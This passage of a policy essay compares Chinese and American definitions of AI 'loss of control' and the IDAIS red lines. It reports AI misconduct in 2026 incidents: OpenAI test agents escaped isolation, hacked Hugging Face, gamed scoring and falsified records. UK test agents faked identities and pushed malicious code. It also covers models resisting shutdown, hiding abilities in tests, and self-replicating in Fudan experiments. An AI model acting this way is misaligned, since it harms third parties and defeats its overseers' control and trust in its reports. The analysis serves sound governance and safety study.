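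The framework has also changed. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced a third version on 14 September 2026, less than nine months after the date on Li's paper. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 both contain a principle called "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control". In 2.0, it was about preventing risks that threaten human survival and development. In the Chinese text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), it instead singles out 智能体行为失控 (AI agents' behaviour getting out of control).

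The new text also uses 失控 for a much smaller danger. A passage about robots that work in groups warns that one machine going out of control (单体失控) could spread disorder to the others. For the larger danger, the text refers to AI "escaping human control" (脱离人类控制).

TC260's text also describes behaviour that would worry most American safety researchers. Some models have refused to shut down and have altered or disabled the program meant to stop them, and others have hidden their abilities during tests. TC260 lists these under "behaviour that departs from expectations". It warns that they make AI harder to control and interrupt, but does not call them 失控 (loss of control) in that passage. An American searching the Chinese text only for 失控 would therefore miss some of its closest matches to the American definition.

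Chinese commentators disagreed about the word 失控 (loss of control) after OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cao reported that OpenAI's models had gone 失控. In *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, Zheng (2026) argued that individual breaches under test conditions don't prove that AI is "completely" 失控 (全面失控), and wanted governments to separate what had happened from the risk that it would happen again.

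Chinese speakers do have a more precise phrase. In *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), the state broadcaster CCTV News translated the title of a UN scientific panel's report on the break-in as the risk of 丧失人类控制, or "loss of human control", and called this "a very serious" way of putting it. The phrase makes clear that humans are the ones losing control, and it would be hard to use for leaked weapons knowledge. But the same broadcast also used 失控 for the general danger, without explaining whether it meant anything different.

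## Degrees of loss of control, tested on real incidents

Under both glossary definitions, loss of control has either happened or not, but people can lose control of an AI system for ten minutes or permanently. The line has to be drawn somewhere between a robot that puts a box in the wrong aisle and a machine that nobody can ever stop, and experts outside the US–China dialogue have drawn it in very different places.

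*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two definitions that came out of large consultations. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report of 2025 counted only cases in which AI systems are outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Around that time, an AI coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. This was a loss of control under a literal reading of the European code, because the user couldn't reliably direct the agent, but not under the 2025 report, because people easily regained control.

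A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also sets a low threshold for loss of control, which it says includes a system that "pursues goals that are different from those intended by human designers or operators". This is much closer to the Chinese glossary's definition than to the American one, so the bill's definition might suit Chinese experts better than American ones.

Stix and colleagues found that other industries use "loss of control" no more consistently. In aviation, it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path. American nuclear regulators use it for missing radioactive material, and cybersecurity agencies use it when an unauthorised person sees personal data. These last two uses are American parallels to the Chinese sub-entry on weapons knowledge, which looks odd to AI specialists. In all three, something dangerous or private has reached the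 wrong hands.

### Three degrees

Stix and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, propose a graded scale:

- **Deviation:** an AI system causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control:** the damage is great, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible.
- **Strict loss of control:** the damage is as severe as it could be and permanent, as in human extinction.

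They don't count a deviation as loss of control at all. The wiped database was a deviation, and so was the purchase OpenAI's Operator agent made when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

The scale ranks events by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to interrupt the harm it has already started. For example, an engineer might switch off a faulty system in seconds and then need a week to end the blackout it caused.

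To find out what experts mean by loss of control, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 relevant scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost. The cheapest came to about $30 billion, and the four that ended in extinction were at the top of the scale, at $550 trillion. They converted each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

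A loss of $1 million scores about 41 and a loss of $30 billion about 71. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at 62, or about $1.4 billion. This threshold comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation.

The exact position of the line is fairly arbitrary, because none of the 12 scenarios falls between $1.4 billion and $30 billion. A line at $20 billion would have sorted them the same way. The 2011 assessment also had a lower threshold of $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If an AI agent did $500 million of damage to a power grid, the incident would be a national-level event by the government's standard but only a deviation on the scale.

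The claim that small events don't count as loss of control is also open to doubt. People who write AI scenarios tend to choose dramatic events, and they are unlikely to write a detailed story with a cost attached about a minor mishap. The lack of small scenarios in the literature therefore doesn't show that they would refuse to call a small event a loss of control.

Stix and colleagues had little information about persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both measures. Every scenario therefore has the same score on each, and in practice the scale has only one dimension. They acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure and that their boundaries are not exact.

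### The 2026 definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control more precisely than the 2025 edition did. As quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), the definition requires that AI systems be operating outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". This settles whether a very difficult recovery would count, which Stix and colleagues had found unclear in the 2025 edition. According to the 2026 report, AI systems were not yet capable of causing such a scenario.

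*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* sorts incidents by whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". These categories roughly correspond to bounded and strict loss of control. Even if nobody could ever regain control, people might still survive, with little say over their own future. The paper favors the narrow definition because catastrophic cases need a different kind of response from ordinary failures.

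*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement on what safety researchers should work on, keeps the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". It includes both cases in which people passively hand over control and cases in which an AI system tries to take it. It also notes that people could deliberately cause a loss of control by releasing AI systems that act very independently.

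Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that most of this literature never says what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry, so influence over things isn't enough. To be in control, a person or group needs four things:

- They can set goals and change them.
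- They have a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening.
- They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of the different parts of their system are compatible.

Control in this sense depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level. A manager can lose control of one project while the company as a whole remains under control. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, for instance if faulty software disrupts the food supply.

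The definition is too broad for an official to use in deciding when to raise the alarm, since Chin and colleagues accept that losses of this kind "have existed for a long time". It is more useful for working out what went wrong. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach from safety engineering in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They consider control lost when a system leaves its safe limits, which can happen even if every component works as designed.

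### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and ran them as agents in an environment meant to be isolated. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got around the isolation and had internet access starting on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained some internal data and four private collections of code. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and didn't intend to release.

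*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scoring, and joined the attack mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They believed it would check whether they had found their answers honestly, but OpenAI had never set up such a check.

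The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but joined in to help one another. About 7% of the agents whose records METR examined also falsified small parts of those records while testing ways to cheat. This could have misled anyone supervising the agents from the records alone, though METR saw no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people rather than the scoring program.

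METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the enormous transcripts. They didn't examine how OpenAI detected the attack, so most of the chronology rests on the company's own account:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the cybersecurity test, but the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
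- **5 July:** after an outage, staff found that agents had taken over an internal software service, and shut it down. Testing resumed two days later.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, according to METR.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had just disclosed a break-in, to ask as a customer whether its own data was affected.
- **19 July:** agents gained extensive access to OpenAI's research infrastructure, which set off another alert.
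- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and stopped the test.
- **25 July:** it stopped all training and use of the main model. Staff found and shut down a related version on 29 July.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among its main findings that OpenAI was unaware of the attack. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

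Chin and colleagues' loop helps locate the failure. OpenAI had the means to intervene throughout, and it stopped the test within a day of understanding the problem. In June its monitoring also worked, but staff made the wrong decision. In the second week of July, staff didn't know what the agents were doing. It also matters whose control one means. By 14 July Hugging Face had shut the attackers out of its own systems, while OpenAI still didn't know that it had anything to stop.

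### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" by agents in a routine cybersecurity test. This lasted from 25 to 28 July, according to the institute's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes. AISI found 19 instances across 122 attempts at two challenges. The agents' efforts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

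Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that agents tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to deceive people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the developer they approached refused the code.

AISI had disabled some safety filters, given these agents open internet access and not told them to stay off it, so they did not have to escape from anything. Its researchers weren't sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world. One could therefore argue that the agents were following their instructions badly rather than defying them.

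AISI noticed the problem on 28 July because of unusual data transfers. It then searched about 40,000 old test transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour. AISI had kept these records, but that is not the same as supervising the agents while they act.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it had reported three other incidents on 30 July in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models could reach the internet only because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured.

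### Four cases

The table applies the two glossary definitions, the Chinese sub-entry and the graded scale to four cases. The break-in at Hugging Face is the real example of the case in the second row.

| Case | American definition | General Chinese definition | Chinese weapons-knowledge sub-entry | Graded scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model makes a mistake, but people can switch it off | Not met | Met in the English version | Not met | Deviation |
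| Agents break into an outside company before staff notice, and people then stop them | Unclear | Met | Not met | Deviation, unless the damage is very large |
| A terrorist gets weapons knowledge from an obedient model | Not met | Unclear | Met | Not on the scale |
| A model runs where nobody can shut it down | Met, unless people can still direct it | Met | Not met | Depends on the damage |

The model that makes a mistake, like the warehouse robot, misses its objective while people can still direct it, so only the Chinese definition of loss of control covers it. Stix and colleagues agree with the Americans on this case, since they would not call the wiped database a loss of control.

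For the break-in, the American answer depends on the word "unable". On a strict reading, OpenAI never lost control, because it always had the power to stop its test. On a more natural reading, people are unable to use a power they don't know they need, so OpenAI lost control of the agents on 8 July and regained it about 12 days later.

The Chinese definition gives a clearer answer. OpenAI wanted the agents to attack practice software, not another company, and it had no effective oversight for much of the time. Either fact is enough to meet the definition. In the British test, only the lack of oversight is clear, because the agents' objective was to solve the challenge and nobody had told them to leave third parties alone.

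On the graded scale, the break-in is almost certainly a deviation, because the known damage is very unlikely to have cost $1.4 billion. The break-in doesn't meet the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, since OpenAI regained control without extreme cost. The literal wording of the European code does cover it.

This result shows a weakness in ranking events by their consequences. If the same 700 agents had broken into a hospital network and patients had died, OpenAI would have had no less control over them, but the event would have ranked higher. Stix and colleagues accept that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse, but the scale has no separate category for those.

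Only the Chinese sub-entry clearly covers a model that is following a human's directions. The general Chinese definition leaves open whose objectives count. The case is outside the graded scale because Stix and colleagues assume that loss of control begins with a malfunction, such as misalignment.

Two of the 12 scenarios are engineered pandemics. If an AI system released a plague that nobody wanted, this would be a bounded loss of control, provided that some people survived and could contain it. If a terrorist made the same plague using a model that followed instructions, it wouldn't be a loss of control, even though the harm would be the same. The distinction still helps responders know whether they need to stop an AI system or find a person.

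The Chinese usage makes sense under Chin and colleagues' approach. The terrorist controls the model, but the government has lost the ability to achieve one of its goals, keeping such weapons away from terrorists.

**The model that nobody can shut down.** An agent that copies itself between computers and obeys nobody meets both glossary definitions of loss of control. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, is harder to classify. Once thousands of people have copies of a model such as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, nobody can switch them all off, but each user can direct and stop their own copy. This isn't a loss of control under the American definition, and probably isn't under the Chinese one either, if intervention by users counts. It could be under the European code's literal wording, because the developer can no longer shut the model down.

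The graded scale works worst for an uncontrollable agent that hasn't yet done any harm. The agent's persistence is as high as possible, but the severity of its harm is close to zero. It therefore matches none of the three degrees, although a government would presumably want to know about it before it caused $1.4 billion in damage.

### What people called the incidents

The organisations involved mostly chose narrower terms than "loss of control". OpenAI's account of detecting the break-in refers to "unexpected model behavior". METR calls it a "hacking incident" and, more generally, an example of misalignment. Anthropic described "unauthorized actions on the live internet" in the British case. In October, AISI published a follow-up about "alignment failures", a term that puts more of the blame on the models than its earlier word, "unsanctioned".

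In a statement summarised in MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), AISI also described "a shift in the risk landscape", because agents can now cause harm even when nobody is trying to misuse them. MLex itself wrote in its summary that the models "went rogue".

Some American experts connected the break-in with loss of control. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, called it the most visceral evidence so far of "what losing control of advanced AI could look like". The Center for American Progress quotes her approvingly and refers to "rogue AI incidents". By writing "could look like", Toner doesn't quite say that OpenAI had lost control. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning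 shot", which also suggests that actual loss of control is still to come.

Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, use the term more freely. One of them said in the institute's *Q&A* (2026) that loss of control "happens incrementally" and that human oversight was already eroding. On that view, whether July's events amounted to loss of control matters less than the trend toward weaker oversight.

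American officials have treated the break-in largely as a matter of company conduct. By September, state attorneys general had opened investigations into OpenAI, and some members of Congress wanted hearings. The US government hoped to discuss with China how to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Center for American Progress. That category includes both a criminal using an AI system and a system acting against its developer's wishes.

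No Chinese ministry is known to have given the July events an official label. Xi Jinping's call that month to forestall loss of control was a general remark, and in the passage that MIRI quotes he also asked for early-warning and emergency-response systems. In a post around the start of September, the state broadcaster CCTV called for distinguishing "a genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. It also argued that Washington should investigate its own companies before asking China to restrict its models. This position may help explain Chinese caution about naming the events, since a label that made the break-in an international emergency could also support American demands for limits on Chinese AI.

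Chinese commentators used 失控 (loss of control) more readily, and Zheng's qualifier "completely" allows for degrees, as does the scale by Stix and colleagues. But in Chinese a partial 失控 is still 失控, whereas the scale doesn't count a deviation as a loss of control. A Chinese expert could therefore call the break-in a limited loss of control while an American using the scale denied that it was one, even if they agreed on what the agents had done.

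## The red lines of the International Dialogues on AI Safety

In March 2024, the Chinese and Western scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) met in Beijing and signed a statement with five "red lines" that they said no AI system should ever cross. The red lines are meant as prohibitions, whereas an agreed definition of "loss of control" would only help officials describe an event. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two widely used models had already crossed one of the lines. There was no agreed test of whether the researchers were right, and nobody had the authority to decide.

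### What a red line is

In the case of an AI system copying itself onto another computer, a definition specifies what counts as a copy. A red line declares that no system should copy itself this way, or that none should be able to. A risk threshold is a measurable level, such as passing half of a set of copying tests, at which a developer has to take a further step. In a treaty ban, governments promise one another under international law that they won't build or permit such systems.

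The IDAIS scientists have no power to ban anything. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes the red lines as an "international coordination mechanism" and describes the list as non-exhaustive. Even a treaty might not settle who had crossed a line. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has been in force since 1975 but has no inspectors to check compliance.

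Other people use the phrase more loosely. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, described red lines as "risks that may be intolerable to the international community". By this definition, a red line is a danger to the world rather than something a machine does. In China, 红线 (red line) is also an everyday term of domestic policy. The best-known example is the 1.8 billion mu (120 million hectares) of farmland that the country is supposed to keep. Surveyors can measure that line, an advantage it has over all five Beijing lines. Ji reports in *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government ‘red lines’* that government advisers at the Boao Forum wanted red lines for AI because of threats to jobs and data security. An American who hears a Chinese official propose "AI red lines" therefore may not know whether the official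 means runaway machines or unemployment.

### The five lines

| Red line | Key words in the Beijing statement | What it forbids | Hardest words to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | A capability | "explicit human approval and assistance" |
| Power seeking | Actions to "unduly increase its power and influence" | An action | "unduly" |
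| Assisting weapon development | "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or break the treaties on biological and chemical weapons | An outcome | "substantially" |
| Cyberattacks | Able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | A capability, judged by its possible results | "serious" |
| Deception | Able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines | A capability | "consistently" |

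A ban on a capability is much stricter than a ban on an action. A model that could copy itself without help arguably crosses the replication line even if it never does so, just as a country can break an arms agreement by owning a missile it never fires.

The power-seeking line forbids only actions, but applying it requires judging whether each action increases an AI system's power unduly. An agent that rents ten extra computers within its user's budget gains power harmlessly. If it pays with a stolen card, nearly everyone would call the gain undue. It is harder to judge an agent that finishes its work and keeps the computers running in case it needs them again.

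Whether a model crosses the weapons line depends on who is using it and what other help they have. A model might substantially help a chemistry student who has only a search engine, but not help an expert at all. In a 2026 statement, the IDAIS scientists wrote that AI gives "substantial virology uplift" in writing laboratory protocols, compared with internet access alone. Writing a protocol is not the same as designing a weapon, but it is close enough that somebody should decide where the line lies. The wording also doesn't exempt governments. Read literally, it would stop the American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories from using AI to improve their designs, a restriction neither government has offered to accept.

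AI systems have probably crossed the red line on cyberattacks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them. The known losses are modest, but the red line concerns what a system is able to do. In April of that year, the IDAIS scientists had already written that some frontier systems could carry out offensive cyber operations that once took specialists weeks.

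The red line on deception is hard to test for, because a model that consistently misled its testers about its abilities would pass their tests. They would have to catch it in some other way, perhaps by examining its internal workings. The line also covers only deception about the other four red lines, so a model that invents sources for a history essay doesn't cross it.

### How the statements changed

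The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the scientists called for research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks from advanced AI. They feared that future systems could escape human control, and recommended red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies, but they didn't say where the lines should be.

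In Beijing, the scientists named the red lines and dropped the shutdown rule, concentrating on prevention instead. Governments would register the largest models and training runs, developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a line, and countries would need adequate rules to gain access to global markets. The scientists also wanted methods for measuring the lines before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing them.

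Participants returned to the subject of emergencies at the Venice meeting of September 2024. The organisers' *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) explains that they focused on enforcing the Beijing lines. The full statement, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), calls for national authorities that can detect and respond to AI incidents, and for those authorities to draw up a global contingency plan together. It also separates red lines from "early-warning thresholds", which are capability levels that suggest a model may cross or come close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, while developers of models above them would need a "safety case", an argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe.

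Verification was a main theme in Venice, though it had barely featured in Beijing. The scientists wanted governments to be able to check developers' claims, and eventually one another's, using independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. Such checks matter more between rivals than allies, since neither the US nor China would accept the other's word that a secret model was safe.

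The scientists had earlier described loss of control mainly as a future danger, but at the Shanghai meeting in July 2025 they declared, according to IDAIS, that some existing systems already had the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts". They asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The word "propensity" added a distinction missing from the Beijing wording, since a model that can deceive its testers but never does is less alarming than one that tries to whenever it can.

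The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The English text of its statement, reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), doesn't contain the phrase "red line". The scientists asked governments and developers to set thresholds for cyberattack capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They wanted a "legal compact" to back these thresholds, not just voluntary promises. They also shifted their focus from machines escaping control to people misusing them. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) highlights the warning that non-state actors with very little technical capacity would acquire some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

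This narrower subject was probably easier for governments to accept. Washington and Beijing both fear terrorists and criminals, and they can discuss that threat without admitting that their own companies might lose control of a model. The scientists still included loss of control among the wider risks for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning.

### Who signed

Twenty-four people signed the Beijing statement, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Fu Ying, the former Chinese vice foreign minister who co-chaired the Brookings–CISS dialogue, also signed.

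Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance were more surprising signatories. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, said that neither had previously expressed major concern about the dangers of frontier AI, but added that their companies were not committing to any concrete safety measures.

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories for the Shanghai statement. They include two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the Chinese industry ministry, as well as a researcher from Anthropic and a co-founder of the Chinese company Stepfun. It lists nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind for the first four statements. The signatories therefore had more influence over scientific opinion, and perhaps over Chinese officials, than over the American companies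 most likely to reach a red line first.

### The Chinese and English versions

The English title of the Beijing statement contains "red lines", but the Chinese title, 北京AI安全国际共识, means "Beijing International Consensus on AI Safety". A search of Chinese titles for 红线 ("red line") would not find the statement.

For the Venice statement, Tsinghua AIR presents the English text as the original and the Chinese as an official translation. Some of the differences would matter to anyone who tried to act on it:

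- **Loss of control:** the English refers to "loss of human control". The Chinese uses 失控, which, as with the Chinese glossary, leaves it less clear who has lost control of what.
- **Tripwires:** the Chinese has 预警触发点 (early-warning trigger points) in one place and 预警机制 (early-warning mechanisms) in another. A tripwire usually sets off a response, while a warning mechanism may only inform people.
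- **Safety case:** the translators variously use words meaning an argument, an example and a report. A developer could hand over a report full of test results without ever arguing that the design was safe.
- **Timing:** in the English summary, developers must make this safety case before deploying a powerful model. The equivalent Chinese sentence doesn't mention deployment.
- **Incidents:** the Chinese refers to 事故, which normally means accidents. A deliberate attack using AI could be an "incident" in English but would be an odd example of a 事故.

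The London texts differ more plainly. The English puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The Chinese figure is roughly ten times lower for money and ten times higher for lives, almost certainly because of a mistake with large numbers, which Chinese groups by ten-thousands rather than thousands.

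The English and Chinese definitions of "non-state actor" also differ. The English definition covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese definition covers anyone acting without a government's authorisation. A private company that hacks foreign networks under contract to an intelligence agency could be a non-state actor under the English definition but not under the Chinese one. American officials have accused China of using such companies, so the two governments would probably argue about this case.

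### Have models copied themselves?

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested two models that anyone could download, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. The Fudan team connected each model to software that let it plan, read files and run commands on a computer that already held the model's own files. They then told the model to replicate itself. They counted a trial as a success if a separate copy was running at the end and could respond.

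In ten trials each, the Llama system succeeded five times and the Qwen system nine times. When something went wrong, the systems tried to work around it, for example by stopping a program that was in the way. The researchers also set up tests in which a system copied itself to avoid a shutdown, and in which each copy made another. They warned that such copying could eventually produce an uncontrolled population of AIs.

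Whether the systems crossed the Beijing line depends partly on the "and" in "approval and assistance". The researchers explicitly approved the copying by asking for it, but they didn't assist once it began. If a system must have both approval and assistance, these systems crossed the line. If approval alone is enough, the trials show only that a model can obey an instruction to copy itself. One could reply that the line forbids the ability to self-copy, and that a system able to copy itself on request could also do so unasked.

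A more practical objection is that the task was too easy. An ordinary installation script can copy files and start a program. The Fudan team removed most of the obstacles a model would face in escaping from a company, such as obtaining its own guarded files, finding and paying for a powerful computer, and avoiding detection.

In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the team tested 32 systems and found that 11 could replicate, including one with only 14 billion parameters. They defended their method by pointing out that earlier evaluations had tested separate skills, while theirs tested the whole task. They also reported cases in which a system copied itself without being explicitly told to, which partly answers the objection about approval.

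The UK AI Security Institute took the opposite approach in RepliBench, a set of tests published in April 2025. RepliBench divides replication into obtaining resources, stealing a model's files, installing them on new computers and keeping the copies running. The best models could rent cloud computers and steal files protected by simple security, but struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running for long. The institute concluded that they didn't yet pose a credible threat. It later reported that success on its replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then.

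The Fudan and British results are compatible. By 2025, models could copy themselves if someone gave them the materials, but couldn't reliably survive on their own in the outside world. The Beijing wording doesn't specify which of these abilities it forbids.

### What counts as improving itself

The ban on self-improvement has become even harder to apply. It extends to creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities", so it covers a model that helps to build its successor. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. More than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned in July 2026 that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

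A model crosses the red line if it secretly alters its own training, but not if it suggests a change to its training program and an engineer reads and accepts it. But suppose a manager approves a three-month project in which agents design thousands of experiments, choose the best results and train a better model, while the staff mainly watch the computing budget. The manager explicitly approved the project as a whole, though not any particular improvement, and the company assisted by supplying the computers. Under a generous reading of the Beijing wording, this project is acceptable, even if nobody understands why the new model is better.

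Requiring a person to approve every change wouldn't help much. An engineer who approved hundreds of changes a day would be in the same position as an officer approving targets every 20 seconds.

Nobel laureates and other experts who met in Rome in July 2026 used different wording in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026). They said that nobody should start fully automated recursive self-improvement "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". In recursive self-improvement, each model builds a better one, which then does the same.

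The Rome wording requires the practical power to stop the system instead of permission to run it. It also applies to organisations and governments, which can obey a rule, whereas the Beijing line describes only the machine. The manager's project would be allowed if the staff could follow what the agents were doing and shut them down, but not otherwise, whatever the manager had signed. The weak point is the term "fully-automated", since a company could employ one person to press a button between generations and argue that the rule didn't apply. The OpenAI break-in also showed that being able to monitor agents is little use if the staff misread the alerts.

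### Turning red lines into measurements

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which turns red lines into something developers can test. It adds "yellow lines" as early warnings, much like the thresholds in the Venice statement. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone, the developer needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

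The laboratory then tested recent models from several countries and found none in the red zone. On self-replication, most were green and a few reasoning models were yellow. Seven months earlier, the Fudan team had announced that two older models had crossed the line. The two groups drew that line differently. The laboratory set it at intolerable risk, which depends on a system's abilities, where it runs, and what could turn those abilities into harm. The Fudan team counted a model as over the line if it could make a working copy of itself. Despite disagreeing about whether models had already crossed a red line, both groups agreed that the world needed red lines. Pan, the Fudan paper's lead author, signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai the same month the laboratory reported its results, as did researchers from the laboratory and Tse of Concordia AI.

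Measurement can't settle every dispute of this kind. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues for independent checks that don't expose companies' secrets. But Dong thinks it naive to expect verification to remove politics altogether, because people must still choose where to set the red lines and which test data to use.

### The Global Call

A much larger group took up the idea in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. Hinton and Bengio signed it. The campaign says in *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA* that its supporters now include more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations.

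The appeal doesn't specify the red lines, so people who worry about mass surveillance could sign it alongside people who worry about extinction. The organisers offered examples separately, including bans on self-replicating AI, on AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that people can't shut down immediately. Governments have not reached the agreement, with less than four weeks left before the deadline.

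### Useful vagueness or empty words

The strongest argument for the vague wording is that scientists, a retired Chinese diplomat and company executives all accepted it. They agreed on five dangers at a two-day meeting, and according to IDAIS, the senior Chinese officials they met on the second day were enthusiastic. If the statement had contained a test for replication, ByteDance's representative would have needed to check whether the company's models passed before signing. Concordia AI suggested in its newsletter that governments could build on the consensus. Others did so to some extent, since the Venice statement cites the Beijing lines and the Shanghai framework puts similar dangers on a scale. In May 2024, Zhipu joined 15 other companies in promising to set thresholds for intolerable risk, although nobody has shown that the Beijing statement persuaded it to.

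Critics can reply that a red line doesn't restrain anyone if nobody can tell where it is. When the Fudan team announced its results, no regulator investigated on the basis of the Beijing statement, and no signatory had promised to act. Futurism made a related complaint about the Venice statement, calling it "relatively vague" on what the risks were and how they might arise.

The signatories might not have kept to more precise wording either. The one clear number in the Beijing statement is the share of AI research budgets that it calls on developers and governments to spend on safety, at least a third. Within weeks, one signatory, Zhang Hongjiang, publicly recommended 10 or 15%.

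On balance, the vague lines were worth having in 2024, when the alternative was probably no joint list at all. Their vagueness has become a bigger problem since then because AI capabilities advanced faster than the work of defining the lines. By 2026, people could argue that models had crossed several of them, and there was no agreed way to settle the question. Precise lines will also be harder to negotiate now that both countries can see which companies they would hurt. A strict line on models that can't be withdrawn after release would hurt Chinese companies that let anyone download their models, while a strict line on self-improvement would hurt the American companies that lead in automating AI research.

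## What a warning between the two governments would have to say

The IDAIS scientists could leave their red lines vague because nobody had to act on them immediately. An official running the incident channel that the two presidents agreed on in September 2026 might have only hours to decide whether an event was worth reporting and how to describe it. Neither government has published any rules for that decision.

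### How the channel came about

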